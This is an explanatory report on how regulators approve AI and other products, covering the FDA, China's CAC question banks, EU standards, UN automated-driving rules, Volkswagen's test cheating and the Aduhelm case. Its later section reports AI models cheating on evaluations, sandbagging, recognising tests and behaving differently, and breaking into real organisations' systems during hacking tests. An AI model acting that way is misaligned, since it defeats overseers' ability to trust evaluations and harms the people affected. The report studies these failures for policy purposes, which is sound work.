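The FDA prescribed the kinds of evidence but not the numbers. A later developer knows that it must test its software on independent data and report results for important groups of patients. It still has to agree with the agency on the number of patients and the acceptable error, probably through a pre-submission. Devices already on the market also provide a rough pass mark, since the developer must show that its device is equivalent to one of them.

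This division is sensible if the right numbers vary from product to product. A limit of 9.2 percentage points for ejection fraction would not apply to software that measures a tumour. But two companies in the same class can then face different pass marks. Nobody has yet seen how the FDA would handle this in Caption's class. In June 2026 a page in the consultancy Innolitics' database, *QVD · Radiological Machine Learning Based Quantitative Imaging Software With Change Control Plan*, still listed Caption's software as the only device in the class.

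In February 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to software that looks for urgent findings in medical images and alerts a specialist. The device was ContaCT, a stroke detection tool from Viz.ai, according to RAPS's *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices*. An order from the FDA (2020) added this class of software and its controls to the federal code nearly two years later. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires performance information on diagnostic accuracy, statistical uncertainty, and effectiveness at triage, for example whether specialists see urgent images sooner. It also requires results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

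Other companies then followed. In April 2020 the FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH, CuraCloud's tool for spotting bleeding in the brain, under the same regulation (FDA, 2020). Unlike Viz.ai, CuraCloud could read in advance what kinds of evidence the FDA expected.

The FDA also requires developers of at least one class of device, software that guides people in taking medical scans, to have a protocol for future changes. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, the protocol must include the measures, acceptance criteria and analysis methods for testing any change within its scope.

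### What it costs to go first

The first company in a new class has to work out with the FDA what evidence is enough, and its competitors then benefit from the answer. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, measured one part of this burden, the extra time in review. She compared the first device in each product category with those that followed, using high-risk devices that went through premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. An earlier draft covered 847 approvals in 249 categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

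Pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than followers, which implies a review of about 21 months for a typical follower and 28 for a pioneer. Stern estimated that the delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of her research from Smith School of Business, reports that the delay took up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Small companies were less likely to go first, as one would expect if they find a long wait harder to afford.

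Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for evaluating a type of device. This suggests that much of the delay for pioneers arose because neither they nor the reviewers knew what a good application should contain, not because reviewers needed time to understand an unfamiliar technology. If so, regulators could shorten reviews by writing down what they expect, without asking for less evidence.

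The guidelines may not fully explain the faster approvals, because the FDA is more likely to publish them after it has handled several similar devices, when its reviewers and the companies have both gained experience. Stern measured speed, so her results can't show whether pioneers received a more careful review or whether later devices were as safe. Her data predate modern AI software, and most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route rather than premarket approval.

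The FDA still sets slower review targets for pioneers than for followers. In fiscal 2025, it aimed to decide 70% of De Novo requests within 150 days and 95% of 510(k) notifications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

### How well have developers tested these devices?

The special controls ask for sound evidence in general terms, and developers have met such requirements with very uneven testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 903 AI devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that the developer had not carried one out. Only 8% of the reported studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and about 2% were randomised trials. Some of these devices may have had better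 evidence than their summaries disclose, and a simple measuring tool may not need a clinical study. Even so, a hospital would often have little evidence for choosing between two products.

Some in the industry think the controls have matured enough to replace part of the review. In October 2025 a maker of radiology AI petitioned the FDA to exempt some devices of four types, including triage software, from 510(k) review if they met additional special controls. This would move the devices much closer to a purely prescribed regime, in which a company checks its own product against the rule. But rules such as the one for Caption's class set no pass marks, so the FDA would be giving up the stage at which its reviewers now decide whether a result is good enough. In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested that accreditation could add safeguards beyond the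 oversight of manufacturers and devices.

Generative AI, which produces text or images rather than a measurement, makes the pass mark harder to set. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed it at public meetings in November 2024 and November 2025, the second of which covered devices for mental health. Caption could compare each estimate with a cardiologist's number, but a chatbot that talks to a depressed patient can give many acceptable replies and many harmful ones, so its developer and the FDA would first have to agree on what counts as an error. The developer may also have built the device on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update at any time. Caption's plan avoids this problem because Caption controls its own model and locks each version before release. A chatbot developer would need its supplier to guarantee that the model will not change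 before it could promise the FDA that patients will use the version it tested.

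## How does approval by a fixed test protocol work for AI?

Before a company can offer a generative AI service to the public in China, it has to show that at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of test questions are free of 31 listed risks. More than 1,200 services have completed the procedure. The European Union has tried to set requirements in advance for a wider range of AI systems but has struggled to finish them. Vehicle regulators working through the United Nations set detailed limits for one kind of automated driving, then chose a looser approach for the rest.

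### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, require companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026) in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*.

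An earlier draft of the measures would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and model output were true and accurate, which no developer could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that scholars publicly proposed changes while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions, and the technical standards that followed gave developers a clearer way to comply. The industry therefore did bargain over China's prescribed standard, but only once and over rules that applied to every developer.

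TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, first published the test figures in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept the same figures and took effect on 1 November 2025. It appears in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The developer writes three banks of questions and tests its model on random samples from each.

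| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, copyright infringement and, for services such as medical advice, gross inaccuracy. For the first bank, the developer needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It should update all three banks monthly.

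The third question bank stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every political question. It has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model must answer nearly all of them.

Suppose a developer's reviewers read 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 88 of them:

$$\text{qualified rate}=\frac{1000-88}{1000}=91.2\%$$

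The model passes this part. The developer must also use software to check at least 1,000 answers. The software flags 96 of 1,000, for a rate of 90.4%, which also passes. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 it should answer, which is over the limit of 15. The model fails because it has to meet every criterion. The developer retrains it to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but also only 283 of those it should refuse, two short of the 285 it needs.

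With samples this small, luck can affect whether a model near the limit passes. A model that would refuse 94% of forbidden questions in the long run has a better than one in four chance of refusing at least 95% of a random sample of 300.

The pass marks are the same for a start-up and for Alibaba, and both can read them before they train a model. The test's difficulty can still vary a great deal because each developer writes its own questions and instructions for recognising a bad answer, so two models may both score 91% on very different tests. The 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers. TC260-003 urged developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it included no test for these abilities.

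The written rules allow some flexibility in these figures. The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. Its main text contains the 90% pass mark, while the sizes of the banks and the refusal limits are in an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003 also left some room to negotiate, because a developer that departed from a provision could explain its alternative and submit proof that it was just as safe.

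### Filing with the Cyberspace Administration

The developer can run these tests itself or hire an outside assessor. It then submits the results with its question set, a list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The written protocol does not cover the next stage, which is closer to a negotiation than a check of the file.

The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. An ordinary algorithm registration was mostly a formality, but public-facing generative models went through a second, much harder filing. The company gave provincial officials test accounts, and they tried the model before its release. If they disliked its behaviour, the company adjusted the model and they tried it again, sometimes for several rounds. No company formally failed, but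 one that had not satisfied the regulator kept adjusting its model.

The CAC does not publish these official tests. The lawyers agreed that the tests focused on politically and socially sensitive content, but disagreed about whether provincial offices ran them or only forwarded documents to Beijing. Procedures also differed between companies and changed within months.

An employee at a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special CAC team had audited the company in its conference room, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The company first failed for unclear reasons and asked other companies what might have gone wrong. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on the second attempt, after months.

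Officials have also wanted far more test questions than the written minimum. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, at least ten times the published figure in each case.

These accounts rely on a few mostly anonymous sources and predate the national standard, so the procedure may since have become more regular. But Pi and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe repeated consultation and testing with local CAC offices, for which they found no explicit legal basis. They also doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed material that companies submit.

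Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments locally. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the later evidence better, at least for public chatbots. App stores have added to the pressure. Some already require a registration number, and TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple now has a page where developers can submit declarations for AI apps in mainland China.

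Despite the bargaining, the CAC handles a lot of filings. It accepted 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on already filed models needed only a simpler local registration.

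A shared protocol probably helps to explain this volume, because companies do most of the testing themselves and submit files in the same format. Developers also repeat the assessment in-house after an important update, so officials don't have to test every version. But the CAC publishes only the successful filings, not how many companies gave up or how long each one waited, so outsiders can't tell how equally it treats them. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* reports that a small industry of agencies now prepares chatbots for the 2,000-question test, so at least the written part is predictable enough to prepare for.

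### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest general rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or controls a safety function in a machine. The most capable general-purpose models follow a separate route with its own code of practice. The requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its developer must manage risks and use suitable data.

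Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these phrases into something an engineer can follow. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If the standard is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer may ignore the standard, but must then use its own methods to show that its system meets those requirements. Authorities can still act against a system that meets every standard but turns out to be dangerous.

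For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the developer makes this assessment itself and no regulator has to accept the evidence before release, so this part of the Act is not approval regulation. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are an exception. Their developers may make the assessment themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. AI inside medical devices and other regulated products goes through the existing approval procedures for those products.

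The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. Their joint AI committee had to cover ten subjects while politicians were still changing the law, and it needed agreement among national delegations made up largely of volunteers. It could not simply copy existing international standards, because those mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself and its goals, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. Engineers also have much less experience writing standards for discrimination than for electrical safety.

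In October 2025, prEN 18286 became the first draft standard to go out for public comment. It covers the quality management system that a developer must run. The other planned standards cover topics such as risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity, human oversight and accuracy. That same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip a final vote on some delayed standards, aiming to have the main set ready by the end of 2026. A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international management standard, but this certification does not create the presumption.

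Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It wanted the rules to start once standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which would let companies plan. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of a year.

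This delay is a disadvantage of relying on prescribed standards, and it doesn't show up when finished regimes are compared. A regulator that negotiates can begin with its first applicant and learn as it goes, as the FDA did with Caption's heart software. The EU had a law, authorities and a start date, but companies had no agreed way to show compliance, so it postponed the obligations for everyone.

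Finished standards should make compliance cheaper and more predictable, especially for small companies that can't afford to design and defend their own method. The standards will probably leave many of the numbers unspecified, as the FDA's special controls do. A device maker has to persuade a reviewer that its numbers are good enough, but most developers of high-risk AI will decide that for themselves.

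### Automated driving

Vehicle regulators can measure things that AI regulators usually can't, such as distances and braking times. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority tests a type of vehicle and approves it before sale. A UN forum writes the shared technical rules, and countries that apply a rule generally accept each other's approvals under it.

UN Regulation 157, which the forum adopted in 2020, was the first of these rules for cars that drive themselves while the person at the wheel does something else. It originally covered one task, keeping in lane at up to 60 km/h on motorway-like roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It fixed many of the car's actions within that task. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If the car asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it must normally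 wait at least ten seconds before starting to bring itself safely to a stop.

The regulation even specifies which collisions the car has to avoid when another vehicle cuts in front of it. Let $v$ be the difference in speed in metres per second, and $t$ the number of seconds until the two would collide, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane. The car must avoid a collision if

$$t>\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

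The first term is the time margin needed to lose the extra speed by braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The car must therefore avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but hitting one that cuts in 10 metres ahead would not by itself breach this rule. The formula also assumes that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

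Manufacturers can design to such a rule, and authorities in Japan and Germany can apply the same one. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Drive Pilot system in December 2021, about a year and a half after the forum adopted the regulation. Besides setting fixed tests, Regulation 157 required from the start that the authority examine the manufacturer's safety analysis and audit its safety processes, and it let testers vary the conditions on the track.

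In 2022 the forum extended the regulation to speeds of up to 130 km/h and to lane changes. How to extend it to a driverless taxi in a city was less clear. Such a taxi encounters cyclists, roadworks, police officers directing traffic and children running after balls, in more combinations than a committee could list. Limits written for every manoeuvre would also have required all manufacturers' cars to drive the same way, and manufacturers could have trained a car to pass the listed tests without it handling other situations well.

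The newer UN rules therefore cover automated driving in general and rely less on fixed manoeuvres. The forum's working party on automated vehicles agreed on them in January 2026 and sent them to the full forum for a vote that June. It prepared one version for countries where authorities approve vehicles and another for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The car has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer supports this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Assessors also audit how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the vehicle's life. Track and road tests remain, mainly to check the manufacturer's claims. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

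These rules still fix the subjects that every manufacturer must address and the kinds of evidence it must supply, but the assessor makes the most important judgement, whether the argument is convincing. That takes more time and expertise than measuring a gap of 26.7 metres, and two competent assessors may disagree. Approval also depends more on trust between countries, because an authority that accepts a weak safety case may be letting the car onto its neighbours' roads as well.

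## Can a system pass a fixed test and still be unsafe?

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold roughly 482,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed their official emissions tests but polluted heavily on the road. Every car sold there needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so this was approval regulation with a prescribed standard. The official test is run on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

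NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* reported that the EPA and California's air regulator found the software only after an independent analysis. The EPA then told manufacturers it would add checks designed to catch such devices. Europe has required on-road tests for nitrogen oxides since 2016, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT (2016)). Traffic and weather vary between drives, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

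Cars can do better in the laboratory than on the road even without illegal software. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) compared official carbon dioxide figures with real-world data on about 1.3 million European cars. Real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Fuel use follows carbon dioxide closely, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres in 2017 would typically have used about 7. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that less than half of the improvement in official figures since 2001 had happened on the road.

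Driving style and traffic, which no laboratory test fully captures, explain part of the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption. But the gap grew almost fivefold, which suggests that manufacturers were getting better at the test faster than they were improving their cars. A test that was merely unrealistic would probably have produced a fairly steady gap. Europe began replacing the test cycle in September 2017, and ICCT expected the new one to cut the gap roughly in half. The fuel figures given to consumers in the United States were already close to real use, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, so a prescribed test can be reasonably accurate.

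### Training on test material

An AI developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, sometimes by accident. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, as it admitted in a correction to the model's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model. The scores it reported came from a semi-private set of puzzles that it had not used in training, which limited the damage.

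Training on similar questions can also raise a model's test score considerably. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, varied the share that came from the Arena, and tested each version on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Other abilities improved little, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

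Chatbot Arena rewards good answers, but a regulator will often want a model to score low, as on a test of hacking ability. Halyard's hypothetical model passed such a test by completing no more than 10 of 200 tasks. If Halyard had a copy of the tasks, it could train the model to refuse those 200 but still attempt most other hacking tasks.

### Models that exploit the test

Models also find shortcuts while taking a test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a search through the centre's old test records. An AI tool looked for cheating, and people checked every case of successful cheating it found.

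Models succeeded by looking up published solutions in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They cheated successfully at about the same rate on 498 software repair tasks, either by finding later versions of the code or by passing the automatic checks without a proper repair. The rate was 4.8% on 15 tasks about known security flaws, where models produced the effect that the scoring system checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. Some of those 15 tasks were private, so keeping questions secret offers little protection if the scoring has a loophole.

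Successful cheating was rare on most of these tests, but CAISI found that attempts were much more common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that all five newer models it checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless even when the testers catch it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

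| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a regulator had set a limit of 100 hours, the same runs would have passed under the first two scoring rules and failed under the third. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An examiner bound to a single protocol could not have used those scores.

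This kind of cheating makes a model look more capable, so in a test for dangerous abilities it is more likely to keep a safe model off the market than to let an unsafe one through. The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes what Anthropic called a lightweight check of 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and hacking tests. The check found no sign of sandbagging that would have changed the results.

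### Submitting many versions

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap between the identical copies was due to chance, but a developer free to choose could have published the higher score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. Their broader criticisms therefore warrant some caution, though anyone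 with access to the Arena could repeat this experiment.

The same luck matters more when the prize is permission to sell. Suppose an unsafe system has a probability $p$ of passing by chance, and the developer can make $n$ independent attempts. The probability of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time ($p=0.05$), the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is $1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51$. With 27 attempts, the number of versions Meta tested, the chance is 75%.

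A regulator could compensate for repeated attempts with a stricter test. To keep an unsafe system's overall chance of passing at 5% across 14 attempts, its chance of passing each one would have to be only about 0.37%. A test that strict would probably also reject many more safe systems.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model given the same questions twice will tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating the test may help less than the formula implies. But a developer that sees the results and adjusts the model can do better than chance, without necessarily making the model safer. The developer can also practice on a similar test in private, where no regulator counts the attempts.

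### Behaving differently under evaluation

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. AI models have become good at detecting tests without anyone programming them to do so, and their outputs don't always show when they have detected one.

Anthropic audits each new model with the help of another model, which plays out scenarios with it. The audit of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 of these sessions. The company also uses a tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into words. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. The translated activity repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model behaved well, but it is hard to know whether it would have behaved the same way with a real user.

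By this method, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because the 43% could include many choices that would have been just as safe outside a test.

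Two experiments give some measure of how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in an earlier model, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much bigger change in one model. peralice gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, then repeated it with one added sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

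This was a single task, which peralice chose because it seemed likely to be revealing, and the post calls its results tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other artificial traps, while still exploiting flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark. Its low score on the traps may therefore be partly because it recognises them easily.

A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting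 real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in a separate set of AISI tests, which deliberately allowed internet access.

AISI published its findings in August, about two months after the model's release. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as very low, but raised the rating to low, citing the incidents. The change was small, but Anthropic's own audit before release had not led to it.

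### How well do the remedies work?

Held-out questions, which developers don't see in advance, are the obvious defence against training on the test. The semi-private puzzles served this purpose for Claude Opus 4.5. Held-out questions work less well against training on similar questions, and they may not stay hidden for long. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that runs its model on its own computers can collect every question the Arena sends it. A regulator would need to use new questions for each application or run the model on machines the developer can't monitor. Secret questions also make it harder for a rejected company to check that the test was fair.

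Random sampling from a large bank of questions makes memorising answers less useful. But it doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, and each retake gives the developer another chance of a lucky sample. For cars, ICCT recommended a different kind of sampling, with independent testers picking vehicles from the production line. This would suit AI too, because the version a company sells may differ from the one it submitted. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the public leaderboard matched the version available to customers.

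They also proposed limiting private testing, for example to three versions at a time, and publishing every score. If a regulator allowed three attempts in total, the unsafe system in the earlier calculation would pass 14% of the time, compared with 51% for fourteen attempts. The limit would have to cover lightly modified versions of a model, or a developer could evade it by renaming the model. Publishing every score would at least let outsiders see how many failures came before a pass.

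Testing after release is the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road, and it deals best with evaluation awareness because the model is doing real work. But it can be slow. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed records of the fourth, which dated from January 2026. The company identified those records only in August. Asking the model is no substitute for reading the transcripts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Any check after release also comes too late for the first people harmed. Volkswagen's cars had been on the road for years before anyone caught the company cheating.

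### Would a negotiated plan have avoided these failures?

Negotiation helps most in preventing developers from training on the test, because the regulator can choose questions after it has seen the model. This advantage disappears if the developer keeps training once it knows the test plan. The two sides would need to freeze the model version before agreeing on the test plan, as Caption does with each release of its heart software, and keep the exact questions out of the agreement.

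A negotiated plan can name one version of the system and require the developer to report every attempt at the test, but a prescribed standard can do this just as easily. Under either, the regulator still has to find out about tests the developer ran in private.

Evaluation awareness is a problem for both negotiated and prescribed tests, because a model can recognise either kind and its developer may not know that it does. Negotiation would not have exposed Volkswagen's software either, unless the company had admitted to breaking the law. But a regulator could use negotiation to ask for more than test scores. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and it learned about incidents inside the company. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to avoid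 detection. A law could require this access from every developer without bargaining.

Halyard's negotiated plan included one test that would be harder for a model to recognise, because it mixed staged attempts at misuse with real customers' requests. Running it this way meant releasing the model to a small group before anyone knew whether the monitoring worked.

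## Does negotiation let developers bend the standard in their favour?

Negotiation gives a developer private access to the officials who will judge its product. Critics' best-known reason to distrust such officials comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Readers now associate the article with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it there.

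Stigler thought that the way to discover a law's purpose was to see who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused part of the shift. Halyard's success in shortening its hacking test isn't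 capture by this definition, because it was a single concession and the regulator may have been right to weigh the cost of a longer test.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would gain if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it completely. They think some weak capture is probably common, and that the sensible response is usually to repair the regime.

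A company can influence a regulator in several ways. The regulator often depends on the company for information, and the company can leave things out. Officials who meet the same people every week may start to share those people's assumptions without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Some officials hope to work for the industry later. Companies can also press politicians to intervene, or threaten to sue the regulator.

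These channels are easier to find than their effects. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in the industry's favour and took a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible but unproven in that case. They are similarly cautious about an 1892 letter, quoted by scholars for decades, in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the new railway commission would come to share the railroads' views. The letter is evidence of what the lawyer expected, but not of what the commission later did.

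### The FDA and Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, brain deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen began two identical phase 3 trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail. In the final data, the drug appeared to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other.

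That May, Biogen's head of research discussed the trials at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and in June the two sides agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next year. At least 40 were meetings of a joint working group. FDA statisticians attended the group's meetings at first. In September 2019, one of them concluded that the evidence of effectiveness was not good enough. The statisticians raised concerns about the analyses, and from about October the group stopped inviting them.

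The FDA then wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen for the outside advisers who would discuss the drug in November 2020. It had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff showed Biogen drafts of the agency's responses, and once asked the company to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's section. The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before the deadline for comments.

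Ten advisers voted that the positive trial could not serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain. In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback. Within three weeks the agency had switched to accelerated approval, with the removal of plaques as the surrogate endpoint. Dunn had told the advisers in November that the FDA was not using plaques in this way, and the agency had stated in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June without consulting the advisers again and over the dissent of its head of biostatistics, and three advisers resigned.

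The FDA had reviewed its own conduct that spring. In an internal report, it concluded that working closely with Biogen was appropriate because patients had so few treatments, though the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". It criticised the joint briefing document because FDA offices disagreed about the data. The agency also told the House committees that results from two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, had linked the removal of plaques to a benefit for patients.

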